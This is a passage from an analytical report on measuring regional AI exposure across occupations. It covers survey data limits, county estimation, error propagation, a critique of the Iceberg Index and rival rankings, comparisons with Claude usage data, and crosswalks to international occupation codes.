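Missing scores can instead be estimated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five existing indexes for 831 occupations, with 211 of the 4,155 values imputed from the other indexes and the occupation's broad group. BLS warns that crosswalks and imputation can affect which category an occupation falls into. It also converts each index to percentile ranks before combining them, so a regional average would show how local occupations rank relative to others, but it would not be a share of work.

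### What the employer survey covers

Most American exposure figures take their employment data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the survey covers about 830 occupations in roughly 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. The sample has 1.1 million workplaces, spread over three years, and 66.2% of them responded.

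The survey leaves out the self-employed, private households and most of farming, which matters little in a city but a good deal in the countryside. If farmers with a score of 0.1 made up 20% of county Y's full workforce, the county's exposure would be 0.27, but the survey would still give 0.31. The same published figure may therefore cover a larger share of the workforce in one county than in another.

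Many of the local figures are also partly modelled. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* explains how the programme fills in workplaces that it did not sample or that did not reply:

1. It takes the workplace's total employment from unemployment insurance records.
2. It looks for responding workplaces of similar size and ownership in the same industry and area.
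3. If it finds fewer than ten, it widens the search to the rest of the state, then to a broader industry group, and finally to other states.
4. It averages the occupational mix of the best matches, usually ten of them, and gives closer matches more weight.

Workplaces in the sample employ about 55% of all workers, so the occupational mix of at least the other 45% comes from this model. BLS reports that the estimates are approximately unbiased. But using data from workplaces elsewhere tends to make places with the same industries look alike. For example, if a small area has an unusual cannery that never answered the survey, the model estimates its occupational mix from other canneries.

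The way employers classify their staff also hides some variety. The survey assigns anyone who does two jobs to the one that requires more skill, so a bookkeeper in a small firm who also answers the phone and serves customers counts as a bookkeeper, just like someone in a large firm who only keeps the books.

BLS publishes a relative standard error with each employment estimate. If the estimate is 5,000 workers and the relative standard error is 2%, the 90% confidence interval runs from 4,840 to 5,160. These errors are usually much larger for rare occupations in small areas. BLS also withholds estimates that might reveal an individual employer's data and does not disclose its exact rules for withholding them.

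### The household survey and small samples

The other main source is the American Community Survey (ACS), a Census Bureau survey of households. It includes the self-employed and farmers and provides figures for individual counties, but it gives less occupational detail for small places. The Census Bureau (2020) offers detailed one-year estimates only for areas with at least 65,000 residents. Analysts studying smaller counties have to use estimates that pool five years of answers, and these omit the two most detailed occupation tables, according to Census Reporter, a guide to the data.

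The Census Bureau (2019) gives the example of Martin County, Kentucky, where 12,000 people live and only five-year estimates are available. It also warns that margins of error are likely to be larger in rural areas.

Margins of error can be large even for a whole state. ArcticStat's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2024) reproduces Alaska's 2021 figures, split by sex. One entry for registered nurses is 1,062, with a margin of error of 533, and one for "nurses, all other" is 112, with a margin of 113. For all service occupations together, the estimate is 25,081, with a margin of 2,845, or about 11%.

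These margins make regional exposure look less reliable than it is, because an average over all workers is more precise than the count of any one occupation. If a survey draws n workers at random from a county, the standard error of the county's exposure is

SE(R) = σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the occupation scores among the county's workers. In counties X and Y, σ is about 0.20 and 0.21. With only 100 workers sampled in each, the gap of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.16. The survey can tell the two counties apart, although it would give only a rough count of nurses in either.

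Detecting small gaps requires far larger samples. To distinguish two such counties whose exposure differs by 0.01, the survey would need about 3,200 workers in each. Real surveys need more than this formula implies, because people in the same household or workplace tend to have related jobs.

### Estimating figures for counties

The employer survey has no county estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2025 Metropolitan and Nonmetropolitan Area Estimates listed by County* (2026) lists every county, but each entry links to the figures for the larger area that contains the county. An analyst who uses those figures gives every county in a metropolitan area the same exposure, so mapping differences within the area requires other data.

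Chopra and colleagues model 151 million workers in 923 occupations and 3,000 counties, which gives about 2.8 million combinations of occupation and county, with an average of 55 workers in each. Neither the employer survey nor the household survey publishes counts in such detail, so many of the counts must be estimates. The resulting county figures can be useful, but the number of counties on the map is a poor guide to how much local information went into them.

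Felten and colleagues reach the county level through industries. They calculate each industry's exposure from its national mix of occupations, and then average the industries using county employment:

R(c) = Σ t(c,i) · I(i)

where t(c,i) is industry i's share of jobs in county c. This adds an assumption, because it requires each industry to employ the same mix of occupations everywhere. An insurer's claims-processing centre and its actuarial office belong to the same industry but employ quite different people, and a county with either one gets the same score for its insurance jobs.

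County data on employment by industry also have gaps. The Alaska Department of Labor's *Why certain employment data are suppressed* explains that a figure may be withheld because it might directly reveal an employer's data or let someone work out another withheld figure by subtraction. The gaps are therefore most likely where one employer dominates an industry, as a mine or a hospital often does in a small county.

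The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes jobs in withheld industries in its published county totals, so an analyst can subtract the disclosed industries from the total to find the number of missing jobs and set limits on the county's exposure. If 10% of jobs are missing and industry scores range from 0.1 to 0.6, the missing jobs contribute between 0.01 and 0.06 to the county's score, which leaves a range of uncertainty 0.05 wide.

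A third method uses the broad occupation groups that the household survey reports for every county. Yao and Shanoyan (2026), in *Measuring AI exposure in U.S. agri-food labor markets*, used it because detailed data are not consistently available for counties, particularly rural ones. At the state level, their results correlate at 0.93 with an established task-based measure. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the method works for counties, because unusual local mixes of occupations within a broad group tend to average out across a state.

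Broad occupational groups also need scores. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, had to use 22 major groups because unemployment claims do not record occupations in more detail. They scored each group as the unweighted average of its detailed occupations, from 0.069 for construction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work. This method counts a rare occupation as much as a common one, and it gives every county's office workers the same score whether they are mostly receptionists or mostly payroll clerks.

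### Where people work or where they live?

The employer survey counts jobs at the workplace, while the standard occupation tables of the household survey count people where they live. In a county with many commuters, the two sources can cover quite different groups of workers. Workplace figures are more relevant to a county studying what might happen to its employers, and residence figures to one planning training for its residents.

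Social Explorer (2026), a data company, publishes both versions of its exposure index, each centred on 100:

| County | By workplace | By residence |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 121.6 | 141.2 |
| Fairfax, Virginia | 121.0 | 129.6 |
| Merced, California | 95.2 | 75.0 |

The residence index seems to be more spread out in general, with high counties scoring higher on it and low counties lower. The 20-point difference for San Francisco therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of commuting. Social Explorer also says the indexes draw partly on socioeconomic indicators such as income and education, so they may reflect more than occupations.

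Ranks are a little safer to compare, but they can also differ between counts by workplace and by residence. Fairfax ranks second by workplace among counties with at least 100,000 workers, but 13th by residence among counties with at least 100,000 employed residents. An analyst who takes one county's figure from an employer survey and another's from a household survey could mistake a difference in how people are counted for a difference in exposure.

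### Occupation mix and work content

All of these methods rely on the fixed-content assumption. Indeed Hiring Lab uses job advertisements instead of employment, but it still weights national sector scores by the mix of advertisements in each metropolitan area.

Suppose the assumption is wrong, and clerks in county Y do less automatable work than those in county X, perhaps because they spend more time with customers. If their true score is 0.4 instead of 0.6, county Y's exposure is (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.25. The true gap between the counties is then 0.16, but the published gap would still be 0.10.

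The true gap has two causes, since the counties differ both in how many clerks they have and in what the clerks do. If E(r,o) is the score of occupation o in region r, the gap splits exactly into two sums:

R(X) − R(Y) = Σ [s(X,o) − s(Y,o)] · Ē(o) + Σ s̄(o) · [E(X,o) − E(Y,o)]

Here Ē(o) is the average of the occupation's scores in the two counties, and s̄(o) is the average of its employment shares. The first sum is the part due to the mix of occupations, and the second is the part due to the content of the work. For X and Y they come out equal:

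| | Mix | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Nurses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builders | −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| All workers | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The published gap of 0.10 is larger than the mix part because it is calculated with a clerk score of 0.6 in both counties, while the split uses the average score, 0.5. Using X's scores instead would make the mix part 0.10 and the content part 0.06, and using Y's would reverse the two figures. Averaging avoids treating one county as the standard.

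Fixed scores set E(X,o) equal to E(Y,o), so the content part is always zero and the index reflects only differences in mix. The index can also show a gap where none exists. If X's clerks scored 0.4 and Y's scored 0.6, the content part would be −0.08 and would cancel the mix part, leaving both counties with a true exposure of 0.31. An index that gave clerks a fixed score of 0.6 would still put X ahead by 0.10.

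The size of the content part depends on how much the work of an occupation really varies from place to place.

### How errors carry through

If the score of occupation o is wrong by e(o) in every county, the error in the gap is

Σ [s(X,o) − s(Y,o)] · e(o)

Because only differences in employment shares count, some errors disappear from a comparison even though they distort each county's own figure:

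| Error in the scores | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations 0.1 too high | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Clerks 0.1 too high | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Clerks 0.1 too high, builders 0.1 too low | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| All scores 20% too high | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Clerks 0.1 too high in X only | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

A rater who scores every occupation too high, by the same amount or in the same proportion, therefore does not change how the counties rank. Errors that differ between desk work and manual work are more damaging, because counties often differ in their mix of the two. The last row shows the fixed-content problem again. An error in only one county cannot cancel out, even if both counties have the same mix of occupations.

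Real counties have hundreds of occupations, which reduces the error in comparisons between them if the errors in the scores are independent. When each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between X and Y has an error of about 0.028. If the same difference in mix is spread over 200 occupations, half of them more common in X by 0.002 each and half more common in Y by the same amount, the error falls to about 0.003.

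Shared errors don't shrink in this way. If a language model overrates by 0.1 all 100 occupations that are more common in X, the gap is still wrong by 0.02, just as it was when clerks were a single occupation.

Errors in the scores and in the employment data both contribute to the uncertainty. In the three-occupation example, combining the score error of 0.028 with the sampling error of 0.029 gives a total error of about 0.04, or a 95% interval of ±0.08. The gap of 0.10 would still be distinguishable from zero, but a gap of 0.05 would not. This calculation assumes that clerks do the same work in both counties, so it understates the uncertainty if they do not.

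### When an occupation differs between industries

The same reasoning applies to industries. Suppose hospital staff are 20% clerks and 80% nurses, and construction staff are 20% clerks and 80% builders. With the scores used so far, hospitals have an exposure of 0.36 and construction firms 0.20. An error in the national score for clerks does not change this gap, because both industries employ the same share of clerks.

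Suppose clerks in construction firms really score 0.4 because they spend more of the day dealing with deliveries and site crews. The industry's exposure is then 0.16, and the gap widens from 0.16 to 0.20. The extra 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) is the content part, which an index with one score per occupation omits.

Differences between industries can also produce differences between regions. A region's true score for clerks is an average over the industries that employ them:

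E(r,o) = Σ p(r,i,o) · E(i,o)

where p(r,i,o) is the share of region r's workers in occupation o who belong to industry i, and E(i,o) is the occupation's score in that industry. If county X's clerks all work in hospitals and county Y's all work for builders, their scores are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives the true gap of 0.16 between the counties. This happens even if hospital clerks do the same work in every county and so do construction clerks.

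Calculating county exposure through industries, as Felten and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem, because their industry scores start from the same national score for clerks. An analyst would need a separate score for clerks in each industry. BLS research estimates of employment by occupation, state and industry provide some of the employment data for that calculation, but O*NET doesn't rate occupations separately by industry.

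## Do published regional rankings agree with each other and with observed AI use?

Several organisations have ranked American places by AI exposure, all by combining national scores with local job figures. If the rankings measure the same thing, the same places should rank near the top. The rankings should also match observed AI use somewhat, although some exposed workers have employers who haven't adopted AI. This section starts with the Iceberg Index, which explicitly claims to allow consistent comparison.

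### How the Iceberg Index is built

Chopra and colleagues collected more than 13,000 AI tools from three sources: Zapier, which automates office workflows; OpenTools, a directory of specialised applications; and software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other programs. They then matched the tools to the skills that occupations require:

1. A language model infers from each tool's description which skills the tool can perform. The researchers guide it with human-labelled tasks from 600 occupations and keep another 300 occupations for checking.
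2. People review the matches and correct errors.
3. Each occupation gets a score between 0 and 100%, which depends on the importance, automatability and prevalence of its skills.
4. The researchers combine the occupation scores using wages and employment, so a state's figure is a share of pay, not of jobs.

A skill counts as automatable if tools exist that a language model could use for the relevant tasks. This is more concrete than asking a model what AI can do, because anyone can look up the tool. But the people who write tool descriptions presumably want others to use their tools, and a product described as reviewing contracts may not review them well.

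Chopra and colleagues call the index an upper bound in one respect, because they assume that a skill AI can perform in one occupation carries over to every other occupation that needs it. They also call it conservative, because it covers only deployed products and not everything the best models can do. The first error raises the published figures and the second lowers them, so it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low overall. The errors may also differ across states. If tools made for banks work poorly in factory offices, the index overstates Ohio's exposure more than Delaware's.

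### What the published method leaves open

The paper names its three weights but prints no formula for combining them. The project's own copy, dated 16 October 2025, contains the same definition in words. In their FAQ, Chopra and colleagues explain what a score means but not how to calculate one. *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up* (Chopra, 2026) refers readers back to the paper for the method. Other analysts therefore can't recompute the index, and because "prevalence" could mean several things, they can't be sure which quantities go into it.

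It is also unclear whether the index includes adoption. The paper's appendix lists the likelihood of adoption across industries as one of four components, but according to the FAQ, the index does not model employers' decisions to adopt. The main text supports the FAQ, describing the baseline index as free of assumptions about adoption. If the scores do include adoption, a state could rank higher because its industries buy new software quickly rather than because AI can do more of its work.

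The claim that the index covers "more than 32,000 distinct skills" is also puzzling. O*NET rates only 35 skills, as noted in the appendix. Adding the 41 work activities and 33 knowledge areas that the index also uses brings the total to only 109. The figure probably comes from multiplying 923 occupations by 35 skills, which gives 32,305. If so, the index counts writing by a clerk and writing by a lawyer as two skills. This would be a reasonable way to store the data, but it would not make the index more detailed than other measures built on O*NET's skills. The match could be a coincidence, since O*NET also lists thousands of tasks and software products.

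The appendix states that the federal employer survey provides employment and median wages for all 923 occupations. The survey covers only about 830, so the researchers must have divided some of its categories among several O*NET occupations, but they give no rule for doing so. They report that the survey covers 134 million workers. The other 17 million workers in the model, about 11%, must come from household data, which has less occupational detail.

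Median wages are also a problem for an index that measures shares of pay, because multiplying the median by the number of workers can understate total pay. If three workers earn $40,000, $50,000 and $120,000, their payroll is $210,000, but three times the median is $150,000. The shortfall is largest in occupations where a few people earn far more than the rest, so it probably affects financial centres more than other places.

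### The state results

Chopra and colleagues report headline figures of 2.2% of wage value for their Surface Index, which covers computing and technology work, and 11.7% for the full Iceberg Index, which also covers administrative, financial and professional work. Washington has the highest Surface value at 4.2%, followed by Virginia at 3.6% and California at 3.0%. On the full index, Delaware, South Dakota, Utah and North Carolina score above California. Chopra and colleagues attribute this to the large share of financial and administrative work in states such as Delaware.

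Differences between states in the Surface Index may come almost entirely from the share of payroll that goes to technology workers. The index counts $211 billion in exposed wages for 1.9 million workers, or about $111,000 each. That is roughly a full salary for a technology job, so the index seems to treat nearly all of these workers' pay as exposed.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the 11.7% includes the 2.2%. It introduces the larger figure as covering occupations "beyond the technology sector", but it also lists technology as one of two sectors that dominate Virginia's value. The answer affects how states compare. Virginia has an Iceberg value of 12.48% and Tennessee 11.6%, a gap of 0.9 points. If these figures exclude technology work, adding the Surface values (3.6% and 1.3%) gives 16.1% and 12.9%, and the gap grows to 3.2 points. In that case, California might rank below South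 Dakota only because the index omits technology work, in which California specialises.

The same paper gives two values for Ohio, 11.8% in one passage and 11.34% in another. Ohio is above both Tennessee and the national average on the first value but below both on the second. This unexplained gap of 0.46 points is large relative to the differences between states, since it equals 40% of the range of individual state values given in the paper's text (11.34% to 12.48%).

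Chopra and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two indexes, which they call "automation surprise", and find it largest in industrial states such as Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee. Tennessee's gap is 10.3 points, compared with 8.9 in Virginia, although Tennessee has the lower value on both indexes. Its gap is larger because its technology sector is small, not because more of its office work is exposed. A planner could easily mistake a large gap for high exposure.

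The index also divides each state's exposure between industries. Chopra and colleagues measure how concentrated it is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market:

H = 10,000 × Σ s(i)²

where s(i) is industry i's share of the state's exposed wages. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equally large industries that would produce the same result. Delaware scores 1,741, equivalent to 5.7 industries, and Iowa 1,463, equivalent to 6.8. The paper recommends targeted policies for concentrated states and broad ones for the rest, which is a lot to base on a difference of about one industry. Delaware is also only three points above the threshold for the "most concentrated" group.

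Newspapers have misread the wage shares as shares of workers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Surface Index covers 2.2% of the workforce, but 1.9 million of 151 million workers is 1.3%. It also repeated a figure of 17.7 million workers in jobs that AI could automate, which is 11.7% of 151 million. The project warns against this reading in its FAQ. A score of 12% means AI overlaps with skills worth 12% of the wages, not that it could do 12% of the jobs.

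### How good is the evidence that the index works?

In one of their two tests, Chopra and colleagues check whether workers move between occupations with similar skills. The text gives 85% as the share of common career moves that are between occupations the index rates as highly similar, but a figure caption gives it as the share of highly similar pairs that match observed moves. A method that rated every pair of occupations as highly similar would score 100% on the first measure. The paper cites O*NET as its source for career moves, so the data may not be fully independent of the skill profiles. The test concerns similarity between occupations, so it provides no evidence about what AI can do or about differences between regions.

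The other test compares states' Surface values with their use of Claude, as recorded by Anthropic. Chopra and colleagues sort the states into leading, emerging and aspiring groups on each measure, and find that 69% fall into the same group on both. Matches include 8 of the 13 leading states and 9 of the 13 aspiring ones. With 13 places in each outer group, the middle one has about 25, counting the District of Columbia. If both rankings use these group sizes, two unrelated rankings would agree on

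(13/51)² + (25/51)² + (13/51)² = 0.37

of the places. The observed 69% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which is a respectable result.

The interpretation of the mismatches is weaker. The index ranks nine places (18%) higher than their Claude use would and seven (13%) lower, and Chopra and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the index identifies exposure before adoption. But if the groups are the same size in both rankings, every step up has to be offset by a step down, so at least two of the seven places must be too low by two groups. Those two would be in the top group for Claude use and the bottom group in the index, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the index rarely underestimates.

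The test also covers only the technology part of the index, not the administrative and financial work that makes up most of the 11.7% and puts Delaware and South Dakota above California. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that technology use may be a poor guide to adoption in other sectors. Even for technology, many people use Claude to write code, so a plain count of programmers would probably predict a state's Claude use about as well as that part of the index does.

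Another argument for the full index is that GDP, income per head and unemployment each explain less than 5% of its variation between states, whereas GDP explains 35% of the variation in the Surface Index. Chopra argues that indicators of jobs and output miss changes in skills, so detecting those changes early requires a measure of skills. But noise would also correlate weakly with GDP. If the 50 states were assigned random numbers, GDP would explain about 2% (1/49) of the variation in them on average.

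Chopra and colleagues recommend using the index as a planning map alongside other data, and argue that governments cannot wait for proof of disruption before they prepare. That is fair, and a state could learn from seeing which of its occupations overlap most with AI tools. The overall state figure is less useful. If the federal government divided retraining money in proportion to exposed wages, Virginia would get only 10% more per dollar of payroll than Ohio, even using Ohio's lower value, so dividing it in proportion to payroll alone would give nearly the same result.

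### Other rankings

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), a Brookings report, scores occupations by recorded use of Claude and counts automated use twice as heavily as collaborative use. Exposure ranges from 13% to 17% in top-ranked places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C., area, and from 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. County values of 14% to 19% are weighted averages of occupation scores, though the report describes them as shares of workers in exposed occupations.

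Indeed Hiring Lab uses its own ratings of almost 2,900 skills instead of O*NET's list. It calculates the share of each sector's skills with potential for "hybrid" or "full" transformation. According to Sellers (2026), in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked*, "hybrid" means that AI could largely handle the skill with people checking its work, and "full" means that AI could do it on its own. The weights come from job advertisements for the 12 months to May 2026.

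The financial website SmartAsset uses a simpler method, calculating the share of each state's workers in 26 high-risk occupations, according to Shelbyville Times-Gazette's *Where AI could reshape the most jobs* (2026). The list comes from Virginia's state labour analysts, whose agency published a report on how AI might change or eliminate occupations, according to WVTF's *Which jobs will be lost or changed by AI?* (2026). In effect, the method gives listed occupations a score of 1 and all others 0.

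| Ranking | Source of scores | Weights | Places | Leading places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Index (Chopra and colleagues) | AI tools matched to skills, technology jobs only | Wages | States | Washington, Virginia, California |
| Iceberg Index (Chopra and colleagues) | AI tools matched to skills | Wages | States | Delaware, South Dakota, Utah and North Carolina, all above California |
| Muro and colleagues | Claude use | Jobs | States and counties | Massachusetts, New York, California, D.C. area |
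| Indeed Hiring Lab | Ratings of 2,900 skills | Job advertisements | 386 metropolitan areas | San Jose, Seattle, Washington, D.C. |
| SmartAsset | List of 26 occupations | Jobs | States and D.C. | Washington |

The rankings agree fairly well about technology centres. Washington state comes first on both Chopra and colleagues' Surface Index and SmartAsset's list, Seattle is second among Indeed's metropolitan areas, and Muro and colleagues name Seattle's King County among their highly exposed counties. Mississippi is last on SmartAsset's list and near the bottom in both the Surface Index and the Brookings report. All of these sources imply that Seattle has more exposed work than rural Mississippi.

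The rankings agree much less about states with many office workers but few programmers. South Dakota and North Carolina both rank above California on the Iceberg Index, but South Dakota is 11th on SmartAsset's list and North Carolina has only moderate exposure in the Brookings report. Digital Planet's study, which estimates job losses rather than exposure, ranks Massachusetts first, with 7.35% of jobs at risk.

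### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement probably depends on how exposed programmers are relative to clerks. Suppose state P has 4% programmers and 10% office clerks, while state Q has 1% and 14%, and all other workers score zero:

| Score for programmers | Score for clerks | Exposure of P | Exposure of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.0% | 7.5% |

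P ranks above Q whenever the programmers' score is more than a third higher than the clerks' score. Measures based on Claude use tend to rank states like P higher, because programmers use Claude heavily. An index that assumes AI can do most kinds of office work ranks states like Q higher. SmartAsset suggests that clerks also partly explain why South Dakota ranks 11th on its list and North Dakota 42nd. South Dakota's large financial sector employs many bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose jobs are among the 26 occupations.

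The size of the gap between places also depends on the method. SmartAsset measures the share of workers in 26 occupations, and Washington's share (5.7%) is three times Mississippi's (1.9%). In the Brookings report, the most exposed places score about 1.7 times as high as the least exposed, and in Indeed's ranking the ratio is 1.5. SmartAsset's list exaggerates differences because it leaves out the moderately exposed jobs that every state has. Texas ranks ninth, with 3.55% of its workforce in the listed occupations (CultureMap Dallas, *Texas ranks among top 10 states where AI could disrupt jobs*, 2026), but the other 96% include people in moderately exposed jobs.

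Indeed's use of job advertisements gives too much weight to occupations with high turnover, because advertisements measure hiring. AI may also affect how much employers advertise. Indeed notes that advertising is somewhat lower overall in highly exposed areas. If employers stopped advertising for programmers because AI could do the work, a city's exposure score would fall even though its existing programmers were as exposed as before.

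Most areas in Indeed's ranking are also separated by very small differences in score. Scores run from about 40 to 60, with an average of 44, and the tenth area, Huntsville in Alabama, scores about 49. The remaining 376 areas therefore fall within about nine points, an average of 0.02 points per place. San Jose's score of 59 clearly sets it apart, but an area's rank among those 376 means very little.

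The rankings are also harder to compare because they use different geographical units. An average for Alabama would hide the difference between Huntsville, one of Indeed's ten most exposed areas, and Gadsden, one of its five least exposed, with a score of about 41.

County maps can produce odder results. Esri, a mapping software company, describes a map on which Wheeler County, the least populous in Oregon, has the highest exposure for hundreds of miles around. California's rural Lassen and Sierra counties also rank high. Esri attributes these high rankings to the mix of occupations, which may be right, since a few government offices can make up much of a small county's employment. But estimates for small counties also vary more by chance, so these counties tend to appear at both ends of a ranking.

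Even where the rankings agree, they are not independent confirmations of each other, because they all rely on the fixed-content assumption.

### Where people use AI

Records of AI use seem to offer a way to choose between the rankings. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the District of Columbia's share of US Claude use was 3.82 times its share of the country's working-age population, the highest ratio in the country. Utah, California, New York and Virginia came next. The District, California and New York also rank high in the Brookings report, and Utah ranks high on the Iceberg Index. The figures for states with little use are uncertain because the sample included few of their conversations.

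The match with the Brookings report is weaker evidence than it appears, because that report's occupation scores come from Claude use. The scores give the most weight to the kinds of work that Claude's customers already do, although they are national and so don't guarantee that use will be high in regions where exposure is high.

Claude use depends on more than a state's occupations. In the 2025 data, a state with 1% higher output per person had 1.8% higher use, although differences in income explained less than half of the variation between states. Anthropic found in its January 2026 report that workforce makeup plays a key role in these differences. Richer states tend to have more office workers, so an exposure ranking could match Claude use partly because it reflects income.

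More recent figures suggest that the differences between states are shrinking. Anthropic (2026) reports that the five leading states' share of use, adjusted for population, fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. If use per person were equal, their share would be about 10%. At the latest rate, states would reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, longer than the two to five years Anthropic estimated earlier. Exposure rankings change much more slowly, because they depend on which jobs a state has. If use evens out, a ranking that matched use in 2025 will match it less each year, even if the ranking was right about what AI can do.

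In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer service were personal and 12% were coursework, leaving fewer than half for work. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A state with many students or hobbyists could therefore rank high in total use without having especially exposed jobs.

Even work-related conversations can be hard to assign to occupations. Managers make up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. A manager's request for code, for example, is recorded as programming. The 2025 state figures also covered only free and individual paid accounts. Programming has since been moving from the consumer service to the channel that developers use to build Claude into their own software.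 A city whose firms automated a lot of work through that channel could show little use in figures for consumer accounts.

Other measures of AI use can rank a state quite differently. SmartAsset's ranking of AI adoption combines a Census Bureau survey, ChatGPT traffic and jobs in AI infrastructure. SmartAsset reports that 18.1% of American workers use AI in their jobs on average. Hoodline (2026) puts the figure for Missouri at 25.6%, although the state ranks only 24th in ChatGPT queries per person. An exposure index would agree with the ChatGPT data if it ranked Missouri in the middle, but would agree better with the survey if it ranked the state near the top.

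## What is lost when scores are carried into another country's classification?

Analysts can join O*NET scores to American job figures fairly easily, because both use SOC codes. Most other countries count workers by ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the International Standard Classification of Occupations, or by a classification of their own. To use O*NET scores there, analysts need a crosswalk, a table that matches one classification's codes to another's.

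A crosswalk can cause errors even if an occupation involves the same work in every country. Suppose programmers in Rome do the same work as programmers in Chicago. Italy's exposure figure can still be wrong if the crosswalk merges programmers with a less exposed occupation and the analyst has to guess how many people belong to each.

### ISCO-08, ESCO and national surveys

The International Labour Organization (ILO) maintains ISCO-08, whose most detailed level has 436 groups, fewer than half the number of O*NET's data-level occupations. Each group has a short description with typical tasks, but no ratings.

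The European Commission's taxonomy, ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), adds more detailed occupations under the ISCO-08 groups and lists each occupation's skills as essential or optional. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* describes ESCO as sharing O*NET's architecture and limits, but unlike O*NET, ESCO does not rate how important a skill is, so an analyst can't use it to calculate importance weights for exposure scores.

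An occupation might require writing, with an automatability score of 0.8, and listening, with a score of 0.4. If O*NET rates their importance at 5 and 3, weighting each skill by its rating minus 1 gives an occupation score of 0.67. If ESCO marks writing as essential and listening as optional, the score is 0.80 when the analyst ignores optional skills, 0.67 when they get half weight, and 0.60 when they get full weight. ESCO provides no basis for choosing between these weights. It also doesn't distinguish an essential skill that a worker uses all day from one needed once a month. And because each occupation has one list of skills for the whole of Europe, ESCO can't show whether clerks in Greece and Denmark use different skills.

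A few countries collect their own ratings. ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) names the United States, Italy and Germany among the few with detailed and regularly updated information on tasks. Italy's Survey on Professions is especially close to O*NET. In 2013 it included direct translations of O*NET's questions, which interviewers put to about 20 workers in each of 796 occupations.

The British Skills and Employment Surveys also ask workers to rate the importance of tasks on a five-point scale. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an AI index from the answers, so it does not need American ratings. The latest wave has complete task data for 5,784 workers, an average of about 14 for each of the 412 detailed occupations in the UK's classification. That average is close to the minimum O*NET accepts for one of its questionnaires, but rare occupations will have far fewer.

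Most countries have nothing as detailed as O*NET. The main alternatives are two international skills surveys: PIAAC, which the OECD runs mostly in richer countries, and the World Bank's STEP, which covers developing ones. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the surveys together cover only 53 countries, and the STEP data date from the early 2010s.

### How codes match

In the simplest case, an American occupation and a foreign group match only each other. The group takes the occupation's score, and the only remaining question is whether the work is the same in both countries.

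Often several American occupations fall into one foreign group, and the analyst has to average their scores. Suppose two occupations with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 map to one ISCO-08 group:

| Weights | Workers in each occupation | Score of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | 0.45 |
| US employment | 60,000 and 20,000 | 0.575 |
| Employment in a country with the reverse mix | 20,000 and 60,000 | 0.325 |

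The score should be 0.325 in that country, but its statistics count only the group as a whole, so the analyst can't know this. American employment looks like a more careful choice of weights than equal ones, yet here it doubles the error, from 0.125 to 0.25. In general the error is

(p − q) · (a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two scores, p is the weight the analyst gives to the first occupation, and q is its true share of the group's workers. The match is therefore harmless if the two occupations have similar scores, or if the country employs them in the same proportions as the analyst assumed. Averaging O*NET's specialties within an SOC code causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

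If the group employs 4% of the country's workers, using American weights overstates national exposure by 0.01. Errors in different groups may partly cancel, but they add up if the country consistently has more workers in the less exposed occupation than the United States does. Ten groups like this one would overstate national exposure by 0.10. As with other errors in scores, the error cancels in a comparison of two regions of the same country if the group has the same share of workers and the same mix of occupations in both.

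In the reverse case, one American occupation covers several foreign groups, so they all get the same score. If two groups should have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the American occupation has 0.5, the crosswalk assigns 0.5 to both. A region with many workers in the more exposed group will then look no more exposed than a region with as many workers in the other.

Many-to-many matches combine the two problems. Suppose an American occupation with 100,000 workers and a score of 0.7 belongs partly to group G and partly to group H, and another with 40,000 workers and a score of 0.2 belongs entirely to H. To score H, the analyst has to decide how many of the 100,000 belong there:

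- If half do, H scores (50,000 × 0.7 + 40,000 × 0.2) / 90,000 = 0.48.
- If a tenth do, H scores 0.30.
- If the analyst doesn't divide them and counts all 100,000 in both groups, H scores 0.56.

A crosswalk that only lists which codes correspond does not show how workers are divided among the matched occupations, and American employment figures alone can't determine those shares for another country. Two analysts using the same crosswalk and scores can therefore publish different figures for the same country.

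Some jobs have no match in O*NET, so even the best crosswalk can't give them a score. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, who prepare material for training AI, often in poorer countries.

### American and Italian ratings of the same jobs

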